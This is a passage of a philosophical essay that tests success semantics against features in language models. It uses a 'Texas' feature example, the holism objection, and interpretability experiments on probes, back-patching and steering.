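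This criterion is close to success semantics. Harding says that a representation is incorrect because it leads the downstream part to behave incorrectly, by treating the input as having a property it lacks. But Harding starts with a property, such as being a noun, and asks whether the activations represent it, while the selection test starts with a feature and asks which property it represents. In principle, we could use Harding's method to choose between "Texas" and "American South" by changing the information the activations carry about one while holding the information about the other fixed. That may be impossible when two properties are closely correlated, and she accepts that in some such cases there may be no fact about which of them the network represents.

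Harding also stipulates the task, so the representations she identifies are relative to it. She does this to avoid the dispute about whether language models can represent the world independently of human interpretation. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, look for a standard in the system's history instead. They require that a state carry information about something in the world, and that evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying that information helped. The selection test can use a standard from either source.

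### Does representation need success?

Yetman thinks it is a mistake to tie representation to success at all. He proposes that a system represents something if it has an internal state that carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state helps cause the behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt it, and it can be robust without being successful. For example, a map of Toronto is still a map of Toronto when Yetman holds it the wrong way round and robustly fails to find his way.

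Success semantics has a partial reply, because it only requires a condition under which someone would succeed, whether or not they actually do. Someone who reads the map the wrong way round would find their way in a city whose streets ran in the opposite directions, so the theory can give the map a content and count it as false. This result is awkward, since the map is accurate and the mistake is the reader's. The theory has more trouble with another of Yetman's cases, in which a reader turns right only half the times the map indicates a right turn, because no arrangement of streets would make that reliably successful.

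The objection is weaker for features than for maps. We know that the map is of Toronto partly because someone printed it for that purpose and other people use it successfully. A feature is usually used only by the rest of its own network. Suppose the network answered "Sacramento" whenever the "Texas" feature was active. On Yetman's account, the feature could be a representation of Texas that the network robustly misuses. That description is natural if other computations, such as the one for naming the governor, use the feature as a representation of Texas. But if the feature were used only for naming capitals, its only remaining connection to Texas would be that prompts about Texas activate it, and an account based on activation alone does not allow for error.

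### Weakly active features

The example treats the feature as either active or inactive, but activation comes in degrees. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes it as measuring "how strongly or to what extent" a pattern is present, which could mean two things. A positive-sentiment feature at half its usual strength on a film review might represent that the review is mildly positive, or it might reflect an even chance that the review is positive. The theory can accommodate the first reading, because being mildly positive is a condition like any other. But a city can't be mildly in Texas, so weak activity in the "Texas" feature looks more like a partial belief.

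A network can resemble Ida, who was unsure of a claim and took a free bet against it. Suppose the network gains a point for a right answer, loses a point for a wrong one, and scores nothing if it declines to answer. It answers "Austin" when its "Texas" feature is strongly active and declines when the feature is weakly active. Declining is better only when "Austin" would have been wrong, that is, when the city is not in Texas. Someone who applied the theory carelessly would therefore conclude that weak "Texas" activity represents that the city is not in Texas.

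Defenders of success semantics reply by considering what Ida would do if she were certain. The equivalent for the network is what it would do if the feature were strongly active. It would answer "Austin", which is right if the city is in Texas, so the weak activity also has the content "Texas". Weng Hong Tang argues in *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* that this reply is unsatisfactory, so the problem isn't settled. But we can at least test the counterfactual in a network, by using steering to turn up the feature without changing the prompt, whereas we can't easily make Ida certain and watch what she does.

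Beliefs have a natural maximum in certainty, but many features have no upper limit on their activation, so it isn't obvious how far to turn a feature up. A researcher could use the highest value seen on ordinary text. Above that value, the network may be in a state it has never been in before, and its output may be poor evidence of how it normally uses the feature.

Strength may also be a poor measure of confidence. Harding instead proposes measuring how certain a probe's predictions are by their entropy, which is highest when the probe spreads its probability evenly over the options. A probe that gives 50% each to singular and plural has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that gives 99% to singular has about 0.08 bits. Entropy measures the probe's confidence regardless of whether its prediction is correct. But the probe is only a stand-in for the downstream part of the network, which may use the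 same activations differently.

We can also check whether a feature has the same content at different strengths by running the selection test separately on strong and weak activity. Suppose that in the example the feature is strongly active on 130 prompts. The network is right on 120 of the 125 that name Texan cities and none of the 5 that don't, a rise of 0.96. On the remaining 70 prompts, the activity is weak. The network is right on 24 of the 35 that name Texan cities and 4 of the 35 that don't, a rise of 0.57. If "Texas" beats its rivals in both groups, we can reasonably treat the weak activity as a less reliable sign of the same thing. If "American South" won in the weak group, the defenders' reply would give the wrong answer for this feature, because the feature would represent different things at different strengths.

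## What is the holism objection?

In the Texas example, 16 of the 200 prompts named a Texan city and still got a wrong answer. The "Texas" feature was right on those prompts, so something else must have failed. Whyte's principle can't account for this, because it identifies a belief's truth condition with whatever guarantees success. Simon Blackburn objected in 2005 that no fact guarantees success. In a passage Nanay quotes, he says that even someone who has grasped a fact may have "an indefinite amount of rubbish in her head, waiting to misdirect action".

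Suppose the boy who wants a cookie rightly believes that the cookies are in the cupboard, but wrongly believes that the cupboard is in the garage. He goes to the garage and comes back with nothing. The truth of his belief about the cookies did not guarantee success.

The mistake also distorts the content that the principle gives his belief about where the cookies are. Whatever he wants to do with the cookies, he will look for them in the garage, so he will succeed only if there is a cupboard there with cookies in it. Because the success conditions for all his desires include the cupboard being in the garage, the principle makes this part of the content of his belief about the cookies, when it should be the content only of his belief about where the cupboard is.

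Beliefs and desires produce actions together, so what any one of them leads to depends on the others. Blackburn calls this the familiar holism of the mental. A collateral state is any other belief or feature that helps produce the same action or output. The usual reply is that an action's success condition belongs to the whole set of beliefs behind it, and that we can work out each belief's share by comparing many actions.

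### Ignorance as well as error

That reply assumes that an action will succeed if all the beliefs behind it are true. Robert Brandom had already denied this in 1994. Suppose the boy is right that the cookies are in the cupboard and that the cupboard is in the kitchen, but he can't get them because the cupboard door has swollen shut. He has no false belief about the door, because he has never thought about it. Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey’s Principle Re-Situated*, quote Brandom's remark that "ignorance is no less a threat than error" to a guarantee of success.

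The two objections need different answers. The boy who goes to the garage has a false belief, so a defender of the principle can blame his failure on that. The boy at the stuck door has made no mistake, so to save the principle we would have to find a false belief he holds about the door, and about anything else that might have stopped him.

The list has no obvious end. González de Prado Salas imagines someone who wants a drink and correctly believes he filled his flask with water. The flask may have a hole in it, the cap may be stuck, or something in the water may make it undrinkable. More fancifully, a wizard may cast a spell on it. John Perry's example is gravity. If someone reached for a glass of water on the moon, the water might fly out over their face, but it is unrealistic to suppose that everyone who reaches for a glass believes gravity has the right strength.

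Perry concluded that true beliefs guarantee success only in normal circumstances. This restriction would be reasonable if we could say which circumstances are normal without relying on what the belief is about. We can't define them as circumstances like our own, because cupboard doors sometimes stick in ours. Some philosophers define them instead as the circumstances in which a creature's ancestors evolved, but this makes content depend on history, which Whyte's principle avoided.

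### The belief that nothing is in the way

Whyte tried to keep the guarantee by adding a belief. On his view, the boy acts partly because he believes that there are no impediments to his getting into the cupboard. This belief is false when the door is stuck, so his failure comes from a false belief. If all his beliefs are true, including this one, he will succeed.

Whyte argues that people have such beliefs, since they wouldn't act without them. If the boy had thought that the door was stuck, he wouldn't have gone to the kitchen. Nanay replies that this shows only that the boy did not believe there was an impediment, not that he believed there was none, since he may have had no view on the matter.

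People also attempt things they think may fail. To try the door, the boy only needs to think he has a chance of opening it, and he could be right about that and still fail. So if we define the no-impediments belief as whatever belief the boy needs in order to act, its truth doesn't guarantee success.

We could instead define it as whatever belief would guarantee success if it were true along with the others. It would then amount to the belief that if his other beliefs are true, his action will succeed. Brandom objects that this saves the principle "only by trivializing it". Suppose someone believes that the moon is made of cheese, and also that if the moon is made of cheese, opening the cupboard will get him a cookie. If both beliefs are true, opening the cupboard will get him a cookie. This follows from logic alone, and would still follow if we replaced the claim about the moon in both beliefs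 with any other claim. The guarantee of success therefore can't help explain why the first belief is about the moon.

Nanay concludes that Whyte has to give up the no-impediments belief, and with it his version of success semantics. González de Prado Salas thinks the charge of triviality is "too quick". Even if the guarantee is trivial for each action, we may still learn something by comparing several actions that share one belief and differ in the rest. He seems to be right, but then anything we learn comes from the comparison, and the no-impediments belief only makes the guarantee true.

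It is even harder to argue for such a belief in a network. Whyte argued that people need some confidence before they will act, but a later layer of a network runs whenever activity reaches it. A language model might have a feature that tracks how likely its answer is to be right, and it might decline to answer when that feature is weak. That feature would be like a person's belief that they have a chance, which doesn't guarantee success. We have no independent reason to expect a network to have a feature that is correct only when nothing will go wrong.

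### Implicit beliefs

Dokic and Engel defend the principle without the no-impediments belief. They agree that nobody has an explicit belief about every possible obstacle, but argue that the beliefs can be implicit, meaning that the person hasn't formed them but the experience of acting would justify forming them.

They base this on how people gain knowledge by looking. Someone who looks out of the window and sees that it is raining doesn't first have to establish that her eyes are working or that nobody is spraying fake rain at the glass. Once she knows that it is raining, she can infer that the rain isn't fake. The same experience supports both conclusions, though she may never draw the second.

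They propose a similar principle for action. If I am intentionally doing something, and a claim implies that I am not doing it, then I know at least implicitly that the claim is false. For example, I don't need to know beforehand that a glass isn't glued to the table in order to pick it up, but picking it up puts me in a position to know that it wasn't. Successful action therefore gives the agent knowledge that obstacles are absent, without the agent having to think about each one.

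But "doing" something in this principle means succeeding in it. González de Prado Salas points out that the implicit beliefs therefore exist only when the action succeeds, but the principle required a false belief to explain why the action fails. If the glass is glued down, my failure to lift it doesn't justify me in believing that it isn't. At best, it justifies the belief that something is holding the glass in place, which is true. So I have acted on true beliefs and failed, which is the case Brandom described.

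This reply seems decisive against Dokic and Engel's definition of implicit belief. They also mention a different kind of state, which could exist before the action and be false when the action fails. People may perceive some things directly as opportunities for action, such as when they see a glass as something they can drink from. If the glass is glued to the table, that perception is wrong.

González de Prado Salas grants that people have such perceptions. But the success of drinking then gives us the content "I can drink from this glass", and he sees no clear way to get from that to "there is water in the glass". A network could have the same two kinds of state. Suppose a feature just before the output only promotes the answer "Austin". Its content is easy to tie to success, because promoting "Austin" succeeds when "Austin" is the right answer. The "Texas" feature is further from the output,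 and its content is supposed to concern where a city is, whatever the right answer is.

### Faults inside a network and obstacles outside it

Blackburn's "rubbish" has several counterparts in a network. One is another feature that is active when it shouldn't be. Suppose the prompt asks for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. The "Texas" feature is correctly active, but so is a "capital" feature, and the network answers "Austin" instead of "Houston".

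A later step can also be faulty. Suppose the correct answer is the capital of Texas, and the features for "Texas" and "capital" are both right, but the step that combines them produces "Houston". If a model's weights are like a traveller's knowledge of geography, this fault is like a false belief that Houston is the capital of Texas.

Other faults don't resemble beliefs at all. A step might work well on most prompts but produce noise when too many features are active at once, which is more like a person's hand slipping than a mistake about geography. This kind of fault partly fits each objection. Blackburn contrasts faults in the agent with faults in the environment, while Brandom contrasts error with ignorance. A noisy step is inside the network, as Blackburn's rubbish is inside the head, but the network represents nothing about it, just as the boy had no belief about the door. The usual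 reply to Blackburn assigns a truth condition to the whole set of beliefs behind an action, but a noisy step has no truth condition to contribute.

Two faults can also cancel out, as when the traveller's fast watch made up for his mistake about the timetable. For example, the "Texas" feature might be wrongly active on a prompt about Shreveport, and an error in the next step might then produce "Baton Rouge", which is correct. The 4 right answers on prompts about non-Texan cities could be due to faults that cancel out in this way. If they are, and we count them as failures, the rise in success for "the city is in Texas" is 0.90 instead of 0.80. But those answers might also be right because a "Louisiana" feature was also active and outweighed the "Texas" one, and we can't tell from the score alone which explanation is correct.

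Brandom's obstacles lie outside the network. For example, a model may answer "Austin" when the answer key mistakenly says "Houston". The model has failed if success means matching the key, but if success means answering correctly, it has succeeded and the researcher has scored it wrongly. A model that uses tools can fail more straightforwardly, as when it writes a good query to a database of state capitals but gets nothing back because the database is offline.

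Obstacles outside the network are often easier to handle than faults inside it. A researcher can check the key, or look up when the database was offline, and exclude the affected prompts. To exclude the prompts on which an internal step failed, the researcher has to know what the step should have done with its input, which may depend on what the input represents.

### The step that names the capital

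Suppose that all 16 wrong answers about Texan cities have the same cause: the capital step, the part of the network that turns a state into its capital, failed on exactly those prompts. The condition "the city is in Texas and the capital step works" then holds on 144 prompts, and the network is right on all of them. On the other 56, the network gets 4 right. The rise in success is 1.00 − 0.07 = 0.93, compared with 0.80 for "the city is in Texas", so the selection test wrongly selects the more demanding condition.

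This isn't a quirk of the numbers. Suppose a condition holds on n prompts, of which the network gets s right, and does not hold on another m prompts, of which it gets t right. If we make the condition more demanding so that it excludes k of the failures and none of the successes, the rise becomes:

s / (n − k) − t / (m + k).

As k increases, the first fraction gets larger and the second gets smaller, or stays at zero if t is zero. So a condition that excludes even some of the failures will beat the original.

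| Candidate condition | Right when it holds | Right when it does not | Rise in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city is in Texas | 144 of 160 (0.90) | 4 of 40 (0.10) | 0.80 |
| The same, excluding half of the capital step's failures | 144 of 152 (0.95) | 4 of 48 (0.08) | 0.86 |
| The same, excluding all of the capital step's failures | 144 of 144 (1.00) | 4 of 56 (0.07) | 0.93 |

González de Prado Salas makes the same point about a frog in criticizing Nanay's proposal that a correct representation only makes success more likely. The frog represents a fly as being in a certain position and shoots its tongue there. It is more likely to catch the fly if the fly is in that position, and more likely still if the fly is there and no gust of wind or falling leaf gets in the way. If we choose the condition that raises the chance of success the most, we have to say that the frog represents the absence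 of wind, leaves and anything else that might make it miss.

The selection test excludes conditions that mention how well the network does, so it excludes "the capital step works" if "works" just means "leads to the right answer". The condition is then trivial in the same way as a no-impediments belief defined as whatever guarantees success. But we may be able to pick out the same prompts without mentioning success. Suppose the capital step fails whenever the prompt is longer than 100 words, and just those 16 Texan prompts are that long. The condition "the city is in Texas and the prompt has at most 100 words" then also has a rise of 0.93. It would be strange to conclude that the "Texas" feature represents the length of the prompt.

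A possible repair is to require that the feature carry information about every part of its content. If the feature is just as active on long prompts about Texas as on short ones, its activity carries no information about a prompt's length, so length can't be part of what it represents. But then success no longer determines the content by itself, because we would also be relying on what activates the feature, as the causal accounts did. The repair also fails when the fault is correlated with the feature's activity. For example, if the capital step tends to fail on small towns and the feature is less active on them, the feature does carry information about whether the step will fail.

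So far, the capital step has failed only occasionally. Now suppose that, after damage to this step, the network answers correctly on only 16 of the 160 prompts about Texan cities and, as before, on 4 of the 40 others. The success rate is 0.10 whether or not the city is in Texas, so the rise is zero. But the feature hasn't changed, because the damage is further along in the network. The same words activate it on the same prompts, to the same degree.

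The contribution test doesn't help either. With the capital step damaged, the network gets only 16 answers about Texan cities right, so ablating the feature can make little difference. Harding's test for misrepresentation has the same problem, because replacing "Texas" with "Louisiana" on the Shreveport prompt won't produce "Baton Rouge" if the network can no longer turn states into capitals.

A defender could accept that the feature has lost its content, on the grounds that an internal state nothing can use isn't a representation. This is hard to believe, because repairing the capital step would bring the rise back to 0.80 without changing the feature. The defence would also prevent researchers from saying that the network identified the state correctly before failing to name the capital, which someone trying to fix the network needs to know.

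If the feature has other uses that the damage leaves intact, the defender can appeal to those, as with the network that answered "Sacramento" whenever its "Texas" feature was active. If it has none, it is hard to explain why the fault lies in the capital step without assuming the feature's content, which is what we set out to explain.

Suppose the damage makes the capital step produce "Baton Rouge" whenever the "Texas" feature is active, and that 10 of the 200 prompts are about cities in Louisiana. The network now gets those 10 right and the other 190 wrong. "The city is in Louisiana" has a rise of 1.00, so according to the selection test, the feature represents Louisiana and is active in error on every prompt about a Texan city. We could instead say that the feature represents Texas and is correctly active 160 times, and that the capital step produces the wrong capital each of those times.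 Both descriptions fit all 200 answers. We prefer the second because we already think that the feature represents Texas.

### Errors that cancel every time

The traveller was lucky that his two mistakes cancelled out, but in a network, two faults could cancel on every input. For example, a network might read messages about a dinner and answer how many guests are coming. It stores the number as the strength of a feature, but always one too low, so five guests give a strength of 4. The step that writes the answer always reads the strength as one higher than it is, so it writes "five" and the network is never wrong.

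According to success semantics, a strength of 4 represents five guests, because the network then answers "five", which succeeds if and only if five guests are coming. We could instead say that the feature misrepresents the number of guests and that a second error always hides the first, but the first description is often better. The strength seemed "one too low" only because we assumed that 4 should mean four. Many programming languages number the items in a list from zero, so the fifth item is number 4, and we don't say that a program using this numbering correctly makes two mistakes.

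Harding's test gives the same result. If we "correct" the strength from 4 to 5, the network outputs "six", which is worse, so on her account the original strength did not misrepresent the number of guests.

But suppose the network also uses the feature to decide whether a table for five is big enough, and that this step uses the feature's strength without adjusting it. When six guests are coming, the strength is 5. The network correctly answers that there will be six guests, but it also books a table for five, which is one seat too small.

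Whyte's principle now absurdly implies that the feature could never be correct at a strength of 5. At that strength, writing the answer succeeds only if exactly six guests are coming, and booking the table succeeds only if at most five are, so no situation meets both conditions. It is more natural to say that one part of the network is at fault. Perhaps a strength of 5 means six guests, and the step that books the table uses it wrongly. Or perhaps it means five, in which case the feature is wrong and the step that writes the answer corrects for the error.

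The table shows that something is wrong in the case of the stored count, just as the traveller's friend did in the case of his belief about the train. If the network only ever answered how many guests were coming, its record of right and wrong answers would be the same whether it made two errors that always cancelled or no error at all.

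## What do experiments show when a feature is right but the answer is wrong?

Researchers can't always locate a fault from a network's answers alone, but they can also decode its internal states, change them and run it again. The first example is a case where nothing goes wrong, to show what a working link between a feature and an answer looks like.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku gives "Austin" a 98% probability of being the next word after "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Lindsey and colleagues traced two routes to this answer. In one, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, which combine with features that promote naming a capital. The other goes from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through "Texas". They found both routes in a replacement model, a copy in which transcoder features replace the MLP neurons, and then tested them by changing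 activity in the original model.

Replacing "Texas" with "California" was one of five tests of the Texas step. In each test, the researchers set the "Texas" features to minus twice their normal strength and switched on features from a similar prompt about a city elsewhere. Each time, the model's top answer became the capital of the new place.

| Features switched on | City in the other prompt | Strength | Top answer |
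|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2 × normal | Sacramento (97%) |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2 × normal | Atlanta (78%) |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8 × normal | Victoria (92%) |
| China | Shanghai | 8 × normal | Beijing (66%) |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8 × normal | Constantinople (93%) |

This is better evidence than removing features could give, because damage alone would be very unlikely to make the model answer "Constantinople". The evidence is weaker for the three places that aren't US states, because their features had to be activated at a strength the model may never reach on ordinary text. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into the circuit.

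In the same experiments, the model also gave a wrong answer when a feature was right. When the researchers suppressed the features for the word "capital", the "Texas" features were largely unchanged, but the model now gave 66% to "Texas" as the next word. It still represented the right state but no longer answered with a capital. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features instead, the top answers were "Albany" (34%) and "Sacramento" (33%), so the model still named capitals, but of the wrong states. As with Harding's use criterion, we can distinguish the two faults by the kind of wrong answer each produces.

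We know where these faults are because the researchers introduced them. The model had answered the original prompt correctly, so the experiments don't measure how often the feature is right when a model makes an error on its own. Lindsey and colleagues also chose examples where their method had worked, and they say it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Researchers have analysed one natural error. When they asked a language model to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. The model has features that are active for people and topics it knows about, and these suppress its default tendency to say that it can't answer. Some of them were weakly active on Karpathy's name. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to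 answer.

Whether these features were right depends on what they represent. If they represent that the name is familiar, they were right, and the fault lies in the later step that treats a familiar name as a reason to answer. If they represent that the model knows the answer, they were wrong. Success semantics favours the second interpretation, because answering tends to succeed when the model knows the answer, not merely when it knows the name. But the intervention only shows that the features contributed to the error, which is true on both interpretations.

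Karpathy's case may be typical of a larger class of errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that when a model draws a wrong answer from its associations with the subject of a question, it relies on nearly the same internal pathways as when it answers correctly. The paper concludes that a model's hidden states mainly reflect whether it is recalling stored knowledge, rather than whether its answer is true. A feature that represented recall could therefore be right while the answer was wrong.

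### When the second step comes too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied natural errors of the kind the holism objection describes. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify John Lennon, whom they call the bridge entity, and then his wife, Yoko Ono. They built 82,020 such queries and looked for cases where a model completed both "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" correctly but got the combined query wrong, so that ignorance of either fact couldn't explain the failure. They also excluded queries that a model could answer from only part of the text, such as "The spouse of Imagine is". This left between 202 and 595 failures for each of six models.

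They tested whether a model had identified the bridge entity by copying the model's internal state at the end of "the performer of Imagine" into a different prompt, which led the model to name and describe whatever entity the state encoded. Their repair, which they call "back-patching", copies a state from a later layer into an earlier layer, at the same position in the same prompt, and runs the rest of the network again. The last column of the table gives the results of back-patching at the end of the first step.

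| Model | Bridge entity decoded when the answer was right | Bridge entity decoded when the answer was wrong | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 41% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 32% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 39% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 66% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 63% |

In three of the models, the bridge entity was about as easy to decode from failures as from successes, which suggests that many of the errors arose later. Biran and colleagues propose that a model stores facts at particular depths. If it identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his wife, and back-patching helps because it sends the state through the earlier layers again. The timing partly supports this. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the answer was right and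 at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. It also appeared later in the failures of three other models, but slightly earlier in those of LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

If the explanation is right, these failures are a problem for the reply that a truth condition belongs to the whole set of states behind an action. The model has correctly identified Lennon and stored the correct fact about his wife, but it fails because the fact isn't available where the model would use it. Possibly none of the states in the set is false, so the failure resembles the boy's failure to open the stuck door, except that the obstacle is inside the network.

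The repair also gives defenders of success semantics a possible reply. The same state that led to a wrong answer in one layer can lead to "Yoko Ono" when an earlier layer receives it, so they could say that the state represents Lennon because of what happens when a working second step uses it. But they would need a reason to call that step the working one, and that reason couldn't assume that the state represents Lennon.

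The study may also overcount repairs, because it counted an error as repaired if any choice of two layers produced the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 possible choices. With that many attempts, some could produce the right answer by luck, though many will give the same answer as each other. To find out how many repairs were due to luck, we would need to know how often an equal number of patches with irrelevant states also produced the right answer. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching isn't yet a practical method, because only some choices of layers work and they have no way to pick them in advance.

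The decoding method could also detect information that the copied state did not contain, because it runs that state through the model's layers again. This matters most for another result, in which the method decoded the correct final answer at the last word of the query in 33% to 65% of the failures. The model may have computed the answer and then lost it, or the extra processing may have completed the second step, just as a powerful probe of Othello-GPT could have worked out the board from a record of the moves.

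Even a correctly decoded bridge entity might have played no part in the answer. Biran and colleagues used three methods to look for information passing from the end of the first step to the last word, and at least one method detected it in 71% to 95% of the failures. In one method, they blocked the connection between the two positions and checked whether the model's wrong answer changed. This is good evidence that the later computation used something from the first position, but it doesn't show that the model used Lennon's identity, because any change in the answer's text counted.

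### Answers a model recognises but doesn't give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that a model knows but doesn't express. They asked three models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model and added the correct one if it was missing. They scored every answer in several ways and measured how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one.

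One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. Matching each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The model's probability of producing the answer was higher for the correct one in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five pairs correctly, and a linear probe trained to recognise correct answers from the model's internal states ranked all eight.

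Across all questions, the probe's score was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best score based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

The probe read the model's state after the model had been given the question together with a possible answer, so the result doesn't show that the model had the right answer internally and failed to output it. When Gemma was answering the question about the bus, nobody had suggested "Volvo Buses" to it, so it may not have had any active feature for that company. The experiment reveals a gap like the one in people, who often fail to recall a name that they would recognise in a list. This is different from failing to use a feature that is already active.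 Biran and colleagues' evidence is closer to what the holism objection requires, because they decoded the bridge entity from the same prompt on which the model failed.

Some of the hidden knowledge that the probe found does affect the model's output on a different task. In Llama, prompting the model to check answers worked well enough to account for much of the smaller gap. But Gemma gave "True" a probability of 0.980 both when asked whether "Volvo Buses" was correct and when asked about "BMW Group".

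Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers, which raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the options. The gain shows that the information is useful, but the probe is a new downstream step that the researchers trained using correct answers. If any such step can determine a feature's content, that content will depend partly on what researchers trained the step to do.

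### A threshold in the wrong place

Sometimes the fault is simpler. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, whether conclusions followed from sets of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and a single edit had introduced an error into each of the others. The model answered "YES" every time, so it was right half the time.

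A linear probe on the model's internal states did far better, scoring 0.96 on kinds of logical argument that the probe hadn't been trained on. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion ranks above a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing would score 0.5. Ranking conclusions by the model's margin, which is its output score for "YES" minus its output score for "NO", gave 0.89 without a probe. Valid conclusions generally had larger margins than invalid ones, but every margin was above zero, so the model answered "YES" every time. The whole distribution was too high by 4.6 standard deviations.

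Subtracting a constant from every margin raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The researchers chose the constant using other kinds of argument, so it contained no information about which of the new conclusions were valid, and the improvement must have come from information already in the margins. This repair is therefore more convincing than back-patching, which uses the correct answer to choose the best layers for each query. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mostly by shifting the margins while largely preserving their ranking.

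The selection test fails badly on the original model, which always answers "YES" and so is right exactly when the conclusion is valid. For any feature that is active on some valid and some invalid conclusions, "the conclusion is valid" has a rise in success of 1.00, even if the feature only represents that the premises mention a dog. The contribution test would reject that feature, because ablating it is unlikely to change any answers, but the test would probably reject a genuine validity feature for the same reason.

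Both tests would work better if we measured success by the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A feature that lowers the margin for invalid conclusions makes "NO" more probable when "NO" is correct, even if the model still answers "YES". The holism objection is weaker against this measure because a fault in the last step no longer hides the effects of earlier steps.

The larger, 8-billion-parameter version of the model had a different fault. It scored 84.8% on the same task, compared with 93.2% for the 4-billion-parameter version, partly because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO". Using its margin with a fitted threshold raised the score to 94.2%. Its probe and its margin scored almost the same (0.989 and 0.980), so the output scores contained nearly all the information the probe found.

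Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the model's output scores. This conclusion may be too general, because their task had only two possible answers, and a shift in one threshold can't explain why Gemma never outputs "Volvo Buses". They also found that when models write their own answers, a classifier using ten properties of the visible text can match or beat probes of the models' internal states. A probe for correctness may therefore be detecting what correct answers look like. Gekhman and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing answers to the same question, though correct and incorrect answers could still differ in style.

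The method doesn't find hidden knowledge in every task. In another task, Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the model whether the ant ended at a particular point. On long paths, the probe scored only 0.58 and the margin 0.54. There was little sign that the model had worked out the answer, so its failures there aren't evidence that a later step went wrong.

### Accurate probes that don't steer

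A network may not use what a probe accurately detects, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean the downstream computation is at fault. If the network did use it, we would expect steering along the probe's direction to change the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* cites 2024 work by Tan and colleagues in which directions from accurate probes failed to steer reliably.

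A probe can learn the wrong property. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, gives the example of a probe meant to find the object a robot should reach for. If that object was always a red mug in the training scenes, the probe may just learn to find the red mug. It would then pass tests on similar scenes but fail when the robot has to reach for something else.

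A probe for the right property can still rely on activity that has little effect on the network's answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B into sparse autoencoder features. It ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating the features at the top of both rankings changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Ablating the same number of features at the top of only the probe ranking changed 6%, compared with 1% for random features. These probe-only features mainly affected the probe's own output.

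A better choice of direction can close some of the gap between a probe's accuracy and its ability to steer the network. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions with the largest effects on later computation. Median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but the probes became much better at steering. So most of the information that made the original probes accurate was also present in directions that the network responds to.

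*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes attempts to make models that process images and text report the wrong colour for an object in a photograph. Ordinary probe directions worked in only 3.7% of 300 attempts on Qwen and on Gemma. Restricting the probes to the main directions in which the models' activity varied raised the success rate to 32.2% for Qwen and 16.3% for Gemma, and from 61.1% to 92.0% for a third model. Qwen's improvement shows that the main problem was the choice of direction. From the 3.7% result alone, we might have concluded that Qwen didn't use its information about colour.

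More accurate probes may also give better directions for changing behaviour, but the evidence is thin. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for directions that predict when a model will abandon its answer. Ablating directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, while ablating one with a score of 0.778 reduced the number of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. The direction with a score of 0.632 had passed a significance test, so it did carry some information about whether the model would change its answer. But the comparison covers only three models, and the paper does not generalise from the exact scores.

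*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites work on models that use tools, in which a probe scored 99% but the model still failed to act. In the paper's own experiments, a probe could detect errors on medical questions, but steering along a fixed direction didn't correct them. Erasing the direction did reduce performance, by 3.6 percentage points, and the reduction was specific to that direction. This is evidence that the direction mattered to the task.

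Steering can also fail because it pushes the network's activity into a state that never normally occurs. For example, some models represent the days of the week in a circle. A straight push from Monday towards Thursday cuts across the inside of the circle, where no days are represented. The output may then be strange even if the model relies on the circle to answer questions about dates. According to *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), steering that follows the shape of the representation moves the output smoothly from one answer to another.

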